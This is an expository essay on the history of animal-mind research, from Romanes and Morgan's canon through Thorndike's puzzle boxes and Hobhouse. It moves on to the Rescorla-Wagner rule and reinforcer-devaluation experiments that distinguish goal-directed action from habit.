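# Learned expectation, conceptual analysis and reasoning, and how to judge understanding in machines

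## The question and the people who first argued it

In learned expectation, past experience leads a person or an animal to anticipate what will happen next and act accordingly. They can do the right thing without knowing why it is right. Reasoning, in the narrower sense some psychologists use, requires more. The reasoner picks out the features of the situation that matter, sees how they relate to one another, and acts on what she has seen. Both can lead to the same behaviour, so someone who observes only the behaviour may be unable to tell which produced it.

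Most people who use a door latch have learned only that pressing the thumb-piece frees the door. A locksmith also knows that the thumb-piece is one end of a lever, and that the other end raises a bar out of its catch. When the latch is working normally, they all open the door equally well. Psychologists began to argue at length about the difference between knowing that an action works and knowing why in the last decades of the nineteenth century, mostly in relation to dogs and cats. Much the same question now comes up about machines that give good answers across many situations.

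### Animal minds after Darwin

Darwin's theory of evolution suggested to many of his readers that minds, like bodies, had developed by small steps. If so, other species should show the beginnings of human thought. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, describe how Darwin looked for these beginnings in *The Descent of Man* (1871) and how his protégé George Romanes carried the search further. Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882) covered animals from amoebae to elephants and great apes, and most of its evidence was anecdotes from people who had happened to see an animal do something clever.

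Romanes sorted behaviour into reflex, instinct and reason. A reflex involved no mind. An instinct involved perception but no understanding of what the animal was doing or why, and normal members of the species tended to share it. Reason covered what individuals learn for themselves, and on his definition it implied "conscious knowledge of the relation between means employed and ends attained". A chick a day or two old learns to leave foul-tasting caterpillars alone. Romanes would have counted this as reason, but the chick may not consciously know anything about means and ends. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan raised this doubt in Encyclopædia Britannica's *Intelligence in Animals* (1911). He also described the opposite extreme, held by St George Mivart, a critic of Romanes, and Erich Wasmann, who studied insects. They denied animals reason altogether, and held that no conceivable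 process of evolution could turn an animal's practical know-how into human thought.

Morgan (1852–1936) eventually took a position between these camps. He doubted that animals reason, but he thought that reason had evolved out of something animals do have. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich report that he criticised the anecdotes in a paper of 1886. In one of Romanes's stories, an orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was too short, while knotted, to reach a key, and the witness wrote that the ape recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". Morgan objected that the witness had seen the untying but only inferred the recognition, and that another witness might not have inferred it. At the time he thought a science of animal minds was out of reach, because we cannot ask an animal, as we can a person, whether we have guessed its thoughts correctly.

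By the early 1890s Morgan had changed his mind. Historians disagree about why. Some point to his views on how mind relates to brain, some to his reading of William James, and some to his experiments on newly hatched chicks and ducklings. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich add a neglected correspondent, T. Mann Jones, who in their view pushed him towards experiment and towards studying how a habit develops. Morgan gives them some support in the preface to *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, where he writes that he decided to observe young birds for himself after a letter from Jones, whose own results contradicted the published ones.

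That book came out in 1894. Two years later G. F. Stout, a philosopher who edited the journal *Mind*, published *Analytic Psychology*, and then a *Manual of Psychology* in 1898–99. Also in 1898, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published *Animal Intelligence*, which had the same title as Romanes's book but used nearly the opposite method. Thorndike shut hungry cats and a few dogs in small cages that they could open by a simple act such as pulling a loop of cord. He concluded that they found the right movement by accident and that success gradually made it a habit.

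L. T. Hobhouse's *Mind in Evolution* followed in 1901, with experiments on animals that included dogs, an elephant, monkeys and a chimpanzee. Hobhouse (1864–1929) was an unusual person to run them, since he was a social philosopher and a liberal. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Leonard T Hobhouse* (Tolman, 1987), he wanted a scientific basis for the belief that people can consciously direct their own progress. For that he needed an account in which the human mind develops from the animal mind in stages but ends up different in kind. Tolman writes as an admirer and perhaps gives the politics too much weight in explaining the work. The experiments were also influential apart from the politics, since Wolfgang Köhler borrowed the problem tasks, with acknowledgement, for his work on apes.

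When Morgan revised his book in 1903, he left most of it alone. The chapter "Do Animals Reason?" was one of the exceptions. He rewrote it completely to include the new experiments, quoting Thorndike and Hobhouse at length and replying to Hobhouse's criticisms.

### Some terms

All these writers shared a set of psychological terms. An *impression* is what the senses deliver at the moment, such as the chick's sight of a caterpillar. An *idea* revives in the mind something that is not now affecting the senses, such as the taste of an earlier caterpillar. A *free idea* can arise away from the situation that first produced it and combine with other ideas. An *association* is a learned link by which one of these calls up another. The sight of the caterpillar may call up the idea of its taste or, as Thorndike stressed, the impulse to turn away, with no idea in between. In his encyclopaedia article,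 Morgan calls an impression that has acquired a meaning in this way a *percept*.

In a *judgment*, one accepts that something is the case, such as that this caterpillar will taste bad. In an *inference*, one moves from something already accepted to something further, such as from "the last one like this tasted bad" to "this one will too". The dispute was partly about whether anything in the chick corresponds to these sentences, which an observer can easily attribute to it.

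A *concept* is harder to define, and Morgan relies on a definition by Stout and the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin. To have a concept is to grasp what a number of things have in common "as distinguished from the particulars which it unifies". Stout and Baldwin insisted on that distinction. Morgan points out that the chick may eat the nice caterpillars without ever thinking of edibility, even though every caterpillar it enjoys is good to eat. It would have the concept only if it took this caterpillar as one case of something more general.

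### Morgan's canon

No one has direct knowledge of any mind except their own. Morgan concluded that we have to interpret animal minds in terms of the human one, but he knew how badly this could go wrong. He imagined an intelligent chronometer that studies other timepieces without being able to open them. Because it has a mainspring and a balance wheel, it would assume that a kitchen clock has them too, when the clock actually runs on weights and a pendulum. He thought people who live with animals make a similar mistake when they explain a dog's behaviour as they would a neighbour's. This is harmless for a farmer or a gamekeeper but not adequate for science.

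His remedy was the rule now known as Morgan's canon. In the original wording of 1894, we may not attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if "one which stands lower in the psychological scale" would account for it. A few pages later he restates the rule and adds the word "fairly". Then, concerned that "faculty" might suggest a mind divided into separate compartments, he rewords the rule in terms of processes, and he returns to this version when he asks whether animals reason. In this version, an observer must not attribute an animal's behaviour to higher mental processes if it can fairly be explained by processes that "stand lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development". In the 1903 text, he also allows us to appeal to the higher processes if we already have independent evidence that the animal uses them.

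"Lower" mental processes arise earlier, and "higher" ones develop out of them. Acting on experience is lower than reasoning because an animal must have experience before it can analyse it. An animal may well be at a stage where the higher process has not yet appeared, so Morgan argues that we should not assume the animal has it without good grounds. The scale ranks processes rather than whole animals. Morgan thought it most likely that faculties vary independently from species to species, and he illustrates this with a diagram in which a dog surpasses a human being in the lowest faculty but falls short in the two above it. He also concedes that the higher explanation, "the dog worked it out", is often the simpler one.

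Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, learned to let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the gate and lifting it. Morgan had watched the habit develop from an accident and judged that experience alone was enough to explain it, though a visitor might have said that the dog understood how the gate opened. The canon therefore called for him to describe the habit as learned from experience. This did not prove that Tony had no thought of means and ends. The description is justified only if the lower explanation is a fair one, which critics of the canon have tended to question.

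Historians also disagree about the canon's purpose. One reading is that Morgan was codifying John Locke's doctrine that higher thought requires language, and another is that he was tightening Romanes's approach rather than rejecting it. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich link the canon to Morgan's experimental programme, which emphasised how behaviour develops. The case of Tony fits this account well, because only someone who had seen the habit form could give the lower explanation. Many behaviourists later cited the canon as a reason to stop talking about animal minds at all. Tolman calls this perverse, and Morgan's rider supports him, since the rider would be pointless if the canon ruled out higher processes.

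### Different words for overlapping things

Morgan, Stout and Hobhouse each distinguished behaviour that rests on experience of concrete situations from behaviour that rests on having analysed those situations. Each had his own terms for the two kinds.

| Writer | Experience of the concrete situation guides action | The products of analysis guide action |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan | sense-experience | reason |
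| Stout | perceptual process | ideational process |
| Hobhouse | practical judgment | conceptual thought |

The match is rough. Morgan treats "ideational" as another word for "conceptual", but a free idea is not obviously a concept, since one can picture yesterday's caterpillar without thinking about caterpillars in general. Hobhouse's "practical judgment" (an anticipation about the case in hand) sounds like more than Morgan's "sense-experience", and Hobhouse did say that animals perceive relations, by which he meant that a relation contributes to the character of the whole that the animal perceives. Morgan kept "perception of relations" for distinguishing a relation from the things it relates. Analysis starts with that act, so his "perception of relations" belongs with reason in the table, while Stout's "perceptual process" belongs with sense-experience. Morgan knew that this was awkward,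 and in the preface of 1903 he says that he would like to use "perception" as the leading psychologists did, but was reluctant to make more changes than he had to.

The word "intelligence" caused even more trouble. Romanes used it as a synonym for "reason". Mivart and Wasmann kept it for conceptual thought, and Wasmann widened "instinct" to include what animals learn. Stout and Baldwin used "intelligence" for both perceptual and conceptual processes. Morgan had proposed keeping it for behaviour that rests on perceptual process alone, and using "intellect" and "reason" for the rest. He compared most of these usages in Encyclopædia Britannica and sensibly concluded that calling an animal's behaviour intelligent tells a psychologist very little. Morgan would call a dog that has learned to lift a latch intelligent and Mivart would not, even if they agreed on every detail of what the dog did.

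It helps to keep two questions apart. The first is which process is at work. Did the sight of the latch prompt the dog to lift it because lifting had worked before, or did the dog think of lifting as a means of getting out? The second is whether that process, whichever it is, should be called "reasoning". Morgan's answer to the second depended on the definition. If reasoning means profiting by experience and adapting to somewhat varied circumstances, he had no hesitation in saying that animals reason. If it means acting in the light of a scheme that analysis has made possible, he thought they probably do not. Hobhouse complained that it was arbitrary to tie the word to a particular grade of analysis, and Morgan answered that all definitions are arbitrary and that he only wanted to be clear about what he was discussing. The choice of definition changes nothing about the dog. But if two people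 say that the dog reasons, and one means that it has a habit while the other means that it grasps means and ends, they will expect different things of it when somebody fits a new latch.

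## How learned expectations guide action

### Tony at the gate

Morgan's front gate had vertical iron bars, and the low walls on either side had similar railings. The gate swung open under its own weight when the latch was lifted. When Morgan first watched his terrier Tony trying to see out, the dog ran up and down the wall for three or four minutes, putting his head between the bars in different places and gazing at the road. He paid no special attention to the gate, though he had often gone through it and had many chances to see Morgan lift the latch. Eventually he happened to put his head out under the latch and raised it. Even then he drew back and began looking out somewhere else, until he noticed the gate swinging and ran out.

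From then on Morgan waited for Tony to open the gate himself. The dog tried fewer and fewer wrong places, but he needed about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks before he went straight to the right gap and put his head under the latch without fumbling. Morgan thought Tony learned slowly because looking at the road has so little to do with getting onto it. At first Tony was not looking out in order to get out, and Morgan doubted that he connected the two even dimly.

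We can describe Tony's learning as a cycle. Being at the railings with the road in view leads him to expect something, though at first very little. He acts, and the result changes what he expects the next time he is there. On the first outing the gap under the latch was like any other gap to him, but by the twelfth he expected the gate to open there. He could learn this without knowing what a latch does, and Morgan was sure that Tony "never had the faintest notion" of how looking out at that spot led to walking into the road.

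An animal can also succeed at a task regularly without getting better at it. One of Morgan's students, Edward Shellard, watched a Scotch staghound that got through a yard door by scratching it all over, from the top downwards, until a paw happened to strike the handle of the latch. After about three years, the dog found this no easier than at the beginning. Both dogs could open a latch, but that alone doesn't show what either had learned. Tony's attempts closed in on the right place, so he had learned something about that place, while the staghound apparently learned nothing about the handle.

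### Meaning without images

Stout would have said that by the twelfth outing the gap had acquired a meaning for Tony, in a fairly modest sense. He remarks in *A Manual of Psychology* that if he meets a dog that once bit him, he can be sensibly cautious without first picturing the bite. The past experience changes how he takes the present one. In his theory, the successive stages of an activity leave traces, which join into a single disposition. A similar situation later revives the whole disposition, and the activity takes a different course from the start. He compares this to hearing a tune for the second time. At a certain point, he writes in *Reply to Professor Angell's Criticism of Analytic Psychology*, we "catch" what it is, and the notes we have heard now mean that tune to us.

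In *The Interpretation of Nature*, Morgan adopted the idea that an animal mainly learns a connection between an early phase of a situation and the next phase, and that its own behaviour carries it from one to the other. He quotes Stout's example of a horse that stops at a place where it once had a feed. Although people say that the horse remembers the feed and infers that there will be another, it probably does as little remembering and inferring as its master would if he took a drink at every public house on the road. He would not have to look back on earlier drinks, or draw a conclusion from them, to stop at the next one.

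In an example Stout takes from Morgan, a chick went through the whole cycle in a short time. At two days old, it had learned to pick out bits of egg yolk from bits of white. Morgan gave it pieces of orange peel about the size of the yolk bits. It seized one and dropped it, shaking its head, then tried and dropped another, and after that it would not touch them. When Morgan put the yolk back, the chick left it alone at first. Then it pecked doubtfully at one piece, only touching it, before it pecked again and swallowed. The peel had changed what the chick expected from small yellowish things, and the cautious peck tested the new expectation.

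The chick only had to learn what to avoid. An animal learning what works has to keep trying and vary what it tries, which Stout calls persistence with varied effort. His best example is a kitten that the physiologist Wesley Mills observed from birth. At four weeks it liked to climb into some bookshelves, and Mills's household barred the way. The kitten tested every part of the barricade, pushed at the curtain, cried, climbed a nearby box and jumped at the curtain from there. It gave up and went to sleep, but tried again on later days until it got in. By the thirty-fifth day it had found a new, much higher route. Stout argues that such persistence is a condition of learning and cannot be merely a result of it, because the animal has to fail before it can learn what works. He also thinks the persistence makes sense only if the kitten is after something. Nothing would make a mere reflex vary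 when it fails, whereas the kitten keeps trying until it is in the bookshelf and then stops. In his view, it may do this without any mental picture of itself among the books.

Stout also says that behaviour guided in this way adapts to conditions that are never quite the same twice. Some of this adaptation requires no learning. A newly hatched pheasant, less than half an hour after first seeing daylight, followed a piece of yolk with its head as Morgan moved it about in forceps. Skilled adults show the same flexibility. A man running for his life over rocks makes every jump a different length, judging each by eye. Stout says he would probably be killed if he stopped to imagine himself flying through the air. So a learned expectation need not come with a fixed set of movements. For example, Tony could expect the gate to open and still approach it from either side.

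Stout's evidence that none of this depends on mental images came partly from a patient called Voit, whom a Dr Wolff described in 1897. Voit sat on chairs and drank from glasses like anyone else, but he could not say what colour a meadow was unless he could see one. He also could not point to the green tablet when shown several colours and asked about leaves, so his trouble was not simply with finding words. When the questioner pointed to the green one and asked whether leaves were like that, he said "Perhaps", as he did for blue, yellow and red. But he could go to the window, look for a tree, and say "green" as soon as he saw it. Asked the colour of blood, he looked helplessly round the room and finally squeezed a pustule on his hand until it bled. He could see that sugar was white but had to taste it before he could call it sweet.

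Stout concludes that the glass had a practical meaning for Voit which he could not turn into images. On this view, I can drink from a glass while thinking only of the glass. The case supports Stout well on ordinary objects, though it comes from one patient, and Voit's searches don't quite fit a sharp division between perceiving and having ideas. When he set off for the window to find a tree, there was no tree in front of him. In summer, when someone asked him about snow, he did not bother to look. He seems to have kept some grasp of absent things, or at least of where to find them, and Stout is careful to write of great impairment of ideas "if not total absence".

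Stout allows that images can occur in this kind of process. He imagines a squirrel that has already eaten a nut and now pictures the kernel as it gnaws another. The picture, he says, prompts and guides the gnawing, as the sight of the nut did before, and the process is still essentially perceptual. The process would be different if the squirrel used a series of such pictures to make a plan before starting. Stout thinks that people do this constantly and that animals, with possible exceptions, do not.

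### The rabbit and the drain

Tony came to repeat an action that had worked, but a dog in a story by Andrew Wilson, reprinted by Romanes, seems to have used its experience to do something new. Nearly every morning this dog chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery, and each time the rabbit escaped into a drain at the end. One day the dog flushed out the rabbit, ran straight across to the drain, and was waiting when the rabbit arrived. Wilson supposed the dog had concluded that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc.

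Morgan did not believe this, and thought that daily experience was enough to explain what the dog did. The sight of the rabbit suggests the drain, and the dog runs there. Hobhouse agreed with him about the geometry but thought the rest of his explanation inadequate. "The dog does not want to catch a drain, but a rabbit", he objected, so the idea of the drain alone does not explain why the dog runs to it. The dog also needs the idea that the rabbit is about to be there. Spelled out, Hobhouse says, this idea is a judgment, "the rabbit will run to the drain", which gives a dog that wants the rabbit a reason to take the nearest way.

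Morgan was rather annoyed, because he felt Hobhouse had restated his view, perhaps in better words. Morgan had already written that experience gives rise to expectations, and had been willing to call them "intelligent inferences", whether or not they deserve the name. "Rabbit at the drain" was just the sort of expectation he had meant.

I think that is a fair account of what Morgan believed, but Hobhouse had found a gap in what Morgan had said. A link between two ideas explains why the dog thinks of the drain, but it would explain this equally well for a dog with no interest in rabbits. To explain why the dog runs there, we have to add that he expects a certain event there and wants it. These additions also explain why the dog acts differently from the day before, which Hobhouse stressed. None of this requires the dog to compare an arc with a chord.

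The story is still only an anecdote, and Morgan's quotation leaves out how the short cut developed. Morgan had seen one develop in Tony. He threw a rubber ball into a right-angled corner so that it bounced off the left-hand surface. For a day or two Tony chased the ball itself. Then he began cutting across to meet it, and by the fourth day he did this reliably. On the fifth day Morgan threw the ball against the right-hand surface. Tony cut across to the left as usual and hunted for eleven minutes without finding it. After some days of practice on the right he learned that short cut too, and when Morgan went back to the left, Tony raced off to the right.

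Tony's expectation clearly changed with experience, but to match whatever had happened recently. Someone who saw only the fourth day might have thought he knew how balls bounce. Morgan never got him to take account of the direction of the throw in his lifetime.

### Habits stamped in

Thorndike thought that most animal learning could be explained without an expected result. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) argues that when a cat shut in a box happened on the movement that opened the door, the pleasure that followed "stamped in" the impulse to make that movement. The impulses behind useless clawing, biting and squeezing gradually died out. By *impulse* he means the direct feeling of doing something, as opposed to an idea of the act or a motive for it, such as hunger. Eventually, the sight of the inside of the box set off the successful impulse directly.

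He timed every escape from these cages, now known as puzzle boxes. Box A opened when the cat clawed a loop, and cat number 12 had 24 trials in it. The cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time, 30 the second and 90 the third. It averaged about 54 seconds over the first eight trials, about 14 over the next eight and about 7 over the last eight.

Thorndike argued that once a cat had worked out what the loop did, it should have escaped quickly on every later trial. This cat took three times as long on its third trial as on its second, and it doesn't seem to have understood the loop at any point in the series.

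In another box, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself or, with other cats, when it scratched. The cats learned to do this too, though neither action had any mechanical connection to the door. The lick then shrank to a quick turn of the head with a movement or two of the tongue. If Thorndike did not open the door after one of these reduced licks, the cat did not immediately try again, although it would have after pressing a thumb-piece without success. He admitted that he could not explain either fact.

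The times are evidence against sudden insight, but they do not show whether the cat expected anything. An expectation that grows a little with each success would produce much the same slope as an impulse that success stamps in, and Tony also improved gradually. The two accounts differ in the role they give the result. For Hobhouse, the dog runs to the drain because of what will happen when he gets there. For Thorndike, the food strengthens the link between the box and the clawing, and the cat need not have the food in mind when it next claws the loop. *On Perception and Imitation*, a short discussion of both men, describes the problem as finding out how consciousness of an act's consequences becomes part of the stimulation that leads to the act. Its author welcomes Thorndike's formula because, where it applies, that consciousness does not have to be part of the stimulation.

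Thorndike's formula, taken strictly, does not easily explain the dog's behavior in the rabbit story. Success can stamp in only what the dog has already done, and if the story is accurate, the dog had never before run straight to the drain. Thorndike would reasonably have wanted to see the dog do this under controlled conditions.

### Putting a number on expectation

Later psychologists found a way to describe the growth of an expectation exactly. The best-known rule is one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. They designed it for cases in which an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, comes before something important, such as food. Let V stand for how strongly the animal expects food when it hears the tone. After each trial, V changes in proportion to the difference between what happened and what the animal expected:

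change in V = learning rate × (outcome − V)

Suppose the outcome is 1 when food arrives and 0 when it does not, and the learning rate is 0.3. An animal that has never heard the tone starts with V at 0.

| Trial with food | V before | Outcome − V | Change in V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The increases get smaller because the food becomes less surprising. If the experimenter now leaves the food out, the outcome is 0, the difference is −0.66, and V falls by about 0.20 to 0.46. This arithmetic describes the revision at the end of Tony's cycle. Engineers use essentially the same correction to train simple artificial neural networks.

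The full rule is famous largely because it treats the animal's expectation as the sum of the V values of all the signals present. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and the experimenter adds a light, the difference is 1 − 1, or zero, so the light gains nothing however often it comes before food. Leon Kamin had found in experiments that rats learn very little about a signal added in this way. Pairing a signal with food is therefore not enough to produce an expectation, and under the rule the animal learns only when its existing expectations are wrong.

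V is a single number, so it cannot record which food a signal predicts. If one tone comes before sugar and another before grain, and the rat likes the two foods equally, both tones may have a V of 0.66. Now suppose the rat falls ill after eating sugar in its home cage, with neither tone playing. The rule changes V only for signals that are present, so both values stay at 0.66. A rat that expects sugar when it hears the first tone should now respond to that tone differently, but a rat with only the two numbers would have no basis for doing so. Hobhouse's complaint about the drain applies here too, since a strong expectation cannot direct the dog's behaviour sensibly unless it is an expectation of a rabbit.

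### Spoiling the reward

We can use this to test whether an animal acts because of the result it expects. We let it learn an action that brings a reward, then make the reward unattractive in a different setting, and see whether it still performs the action. Suppose Tony has had a bad fight in the road, on a walk that began at the back door. If he lifts the latch because he expects to get into the road, he should now leave the latch alone. If the sight of the gap merely triggers the movement, he should lift the latch as before, at least the first time.

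Morgan reports a similar, earlier test by Alexander Hill, who made a reward available instead of spoiling one. Hill's fox terrier Peter had learned to open a box by lifting a stiff latch with his nose. He did this as a game whenever he saw the box closed, and there was never any food inside. One morning, after Peter had gone without supper, Hill shut a hot grilled bone in the box and let him find it alone. Peter smelled the bone, ducked his head as if to lift the latch, stopped, pushed the box about and wandered off. Hours later he went straight to the box and opened it. The same thing happened two weeks later. Hill said that Peter knew how to open the box and knew that there was meat in it, but did not connect the two facts. He also suspected that the smell had distracted the dog, and that Peter associated lifting the latch with pleasing people. Hill could not test this further because Peter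 now searched the box for food every time he opened it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, report two properly controlled experiments. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and strictly alternated within each session in the second. Rats in the experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food they had earned, which gave them a reason to stop pressing, while rats in the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually produce such an aversion by making a rat feel sick after it has eaten the food.

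Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, so they had to rely on what they had learned earlier. If pressing had still produced the nasty food, they could have learned during the test that it was no longer worth doing. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. The sickness itself cannot explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and a further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

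Neither a stamped-in impulse nor a single number like V predicts this. Both groups had the same lever, box and history of successful presses, and differed only in their attitude to the particular food that pressing had earned. The rats must have retained some connection between pressing and that food, so Hobhouse's account of the dog fits them better than Thorndike's account of the cat. But a rat can know that pressing brings sugar without having any idea how the lever works, and can know as little about the food dispenser as Tony did about the latch.

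### When the test fails

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) recounts a finding by Dickinson and his colleagues. After devaluation, moderately trained rats pressed less for food they no longer wanted, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. The usual interpretation is that two systems compete, and that the habit system takes over with enough practice. The goal-directed system uses the expected result, while the habit system, much like the one Thorndike described, links the situation directly to the response.

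Dickinson later suggested why practice might have this effect. A rat that presses at a high and steady rate rarely experiences what happens when it does not press, so its knowledge that the food depends on pressing may weaken. If so, the number of repetitions matters less than whether the animal still sees what happens when it does something else.

A rat can also fail the test without having formed a habit. To pass, it must know what the action brings and take account of how much it now wants that result. Rats that learned to press a lever while hungry keep pressing when full, unless they have previously eaten that food on a full stomach. They seem to have to learn that the food is less appealing in that state. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, damaged a part of the brain concerned with taste. Their rats learned to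 press levers and pull chains normally, but devaluing a food had less effect on them. The researchers took this as evidence that the region helps animals remember how good a food is. A rat with this damage might expect the right food and still work for it because it has not registered that the food is now worth less.

The effect of practice has been surprisingly hard to find in people, and before 2018 only one published experiment had done so. Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns, training 16 of them for one day and 15 for three days. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

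De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a result like this and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group saw each of three signals twice, and the other saw each signal 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. The longer training did not make these useless presses more common. Thirty-three trials is little practice compared with years of opening the same front door, but two of the other attempts used Tricomi's own task and also failed.

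Two more teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of the extra training. But when they sorted the participants by how they had behaved, they found that most people in both groups had kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten too much of. They concluded that the task created habits so easily that one day of training was enough.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it immediately and might have been happy to save it for later. If so, they were acting on an expected result, and the experimenters were wrong to assume that it no longer attracted them. Others may have pressed because they were bored.

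To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one of the rewards by turning it into a loss. They analysed results from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. The extra training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who persisted tended to be people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, and some had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera, though they had not planned that reanalysis. They had also expected a single group of goal-directed participants but found two groups. A correlation cannot rule out that a few participants had real habits. Still, this pattern is a serious problem for anyone who wants to classify a particular person's behaviour as habitual because they kept pressing.

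The same uncertainty affects research on psychiatric conditions. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than others to go on avoiding a shock that can no longer occur. This may mean they form unusually strong habits. Another explanation is that they have difficulty using what they know about the results of their actions to control what they do. De Wit and colleagues think their failures to produce habits through training favour this second explanation.

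People's habits may show more clearly when they have no time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people practised one response and then had to switch to another. When they had to respond very quickly, they gave the old response, but with slightly longer to prepare, they gave the right one. If someone replaced the latch on your front door, you might well reach for the old one for a week, even though you always knew which one opened the door.

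## Responding to a relation and perceiving it

A rat can press a lever for sugar without knowing what connects the lever to the sugar. To understand the mechanism, it would have to notice a relation between the parts, such as one moving another. Morgan thought that animals act on relations all the time but probably never notice them. He spent two chapters of his book on the difference between acting on a relation and noticing it, using a stick as one of his examples.

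### Tony and the knobbed stick

The stick was a knob-kerrie, an African club with a heavy knob at one end. When Morgan first threw it, Tony picked it up by the middle and had to carry it lopsided. After an hour or two of fetching, he picked it up near the knob, where it balanced. Morgan could state that the stick's centre of gravity was within about seven inches of the knob end. He saw no reason to think that Tony perceived this, since Tony had found the place by trying different grips and keeping the comfortable one.

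Tony's grip did depend on where the weight was. With a lighter knob, he would have settled on a different place. Morgan also describes a dog with two similar objects in front of it, one nearer than the other. The dog springs differently depending on which it is after, so unless it is an unconscious automaton, its experience must also differ in a way that reflects the distance. Morgan still denied that the dog perceives the distance as a relation, because he thought this takes more than acting on the distance and having an experience that reflects it.

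### Looking back

Morgan imagines a small child with three counters, two red and one blue. The child looks at a red one, then the other red one, then the blue one. Morgan calls the counter that has the child's attention *focal*, and whatever the child is only dimly aware of *marginal*. Moving from red to blue feels different from moving from red to red, but the child is interested in the counters, not the moves, so the feeling stays marginal.

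Morgan says the similarity and the difference lie in these transitions. A blue counter on its own is not dissimilar to anything. He argues that nobody can fully perceive a transition while it is happening, because a relation needs two terms. While the child's attention is still moving to the blue counter, the second term is missing, and once the child's attention gets there, the counter occupies it. To perceive the difference, the child has to look back after the transition is over and attend to the transition instead of to either counter. Morgan calls this retrospection or reflection.

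Hobhouse (1913), in *Development and Purpose*, gives an example of something we notice only afterwards. A clock strikes while he is absorbed in writing. He clearly hears only the last two or three strokes, but as he notices them he is also aware of several earlier ones. On Morgan's account, transitions are a bit like those earlier strokes. They have some effect on us when they happen, and we can attend to them later if we have a reason to.

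You can try this with two dots on a page, *a* and *c*. You look first at *a*, with *c* at the edge of your attention, and then at *c*, with *a* at the edge. When you then look at the gap between them and think about how far apart they are, neither dot is focal any longer. Morgan treats this as looking back, though it may seem too quick, because you can do it only after each dot has been focal. He concedes that the reflection is "only embryonic and germinal".

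Morgan next added a dot *b* that continues the row at the same spacing. You can see that the step from *a* to *c* matches the step from *c* to *b* in both distance and direction. He then put *d* and *e* on either side of *c*, closer to it and along a different line. The step from *d* to *c* matches the step from *c* to *e*, but the step from *c* to *d* differs from the step from *c* to *a*. You are now comparing one relation with another. Morgan thought this takes no new ability, since your attention passes from relation to relation just as it passed from dot to dot, and you look back on that transition too. You have also been looking at the dots one after another, and he suspected that most readers would not notice the order until he mentioned it.

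Morgan expected critics to accuse him of cheating. They would say that he claims to explain how a mind that perceives no relations comes to perceive them, but slips relations into the child's experience under another name. He replies that he makes this assumption openly. In his view, experience is continuous, so it includes the passage from one counter to the next as well as the counters, and the passage becomes a relation for the child only when the child attends to it. He also concedes that we have no good words for the earlier stage. His best description is that the child senses two sweets as similar but does not perceive their similarity.

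The reply answers the charge of cheating but does not explain how a mind that has never looked back begins to do so. Morgan knew that this was among the hardest steps in mental evolution to explain, and he did not claim his explanation was complete. It mattered to him because he thought that if this one step could happen naturally, nobody could seriously doubt that the whole human mind had evolved. In a 1903 note he says he would now write of making a relation focal "as such", and that the main thing is to separate relations out as distinct factors of thought, chiefly by comparison. This version is easier to defend because one can compare two gaps between dots without studying one's own mind.

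An adult may find the child's condition hard to imagine. Once we have perceived relations of space, time and number, they form a background to everything we see, even when we are not thinking about them. The sportsman and his dog both recognise the partridge he has shot, but in Morgan's view only the sportsman sees it against such a background. The dog recognises a bit of biscuit as a street urchin recognises a halfpenny, without stopping to compare it with earlier ones.

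### Counting straws

Morgan's most difficult cases involved numbers. At the London Zoo, a chimpanzee called Sally learned to hand her keeper the number of straws he asked for, up to five and later more. Morgan watched her try sixteen times, and she was right eleven times. If she had been guessing among five numbers, she would have been right about three times on average, so she had clearly learned something. He thought she had learned to tell a group of three from a group of four by the different impressions they make.

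People can do this as well. Morgan said he could recognise a group of up to sixty-four sounds as a group without counting them, and he thought a clever dog might tell playing cards apart, from ace to ten, in the same way. To perceive the numbers as such, Sally would have had to attend to how three is related to four, and her answers don't show whether she did. Morgan was more cautious about her than about the dogs, and allowed that, with her keeper's help, she might be acquiring the rudiments of reflection.

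### Sticks and railings

If Tony perceived relations in space, one would expect this to help him when a stick was too long to go through a gap. Morgan threw sticks into a field behind vertical rails about six inches apart and called him back. Tony could easily get through, but a stick held by the middle caught at both ends. He would push and struggle, then drop the stick and come through without it. When Morgan sent him back, he would put his head between the rails, seize the stick by the middle again and pull.

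On the second day, Morgan used a stick about nine inches long, and Tony learned to bring it between the rails by holding his head on one side. When Tony tried this with a longer stick, it caught. By the end of the day he had found that he could run round through an open fence nearby, and he preferred that route from then on. On the third day he was no better at bringing a long stick between the rails.

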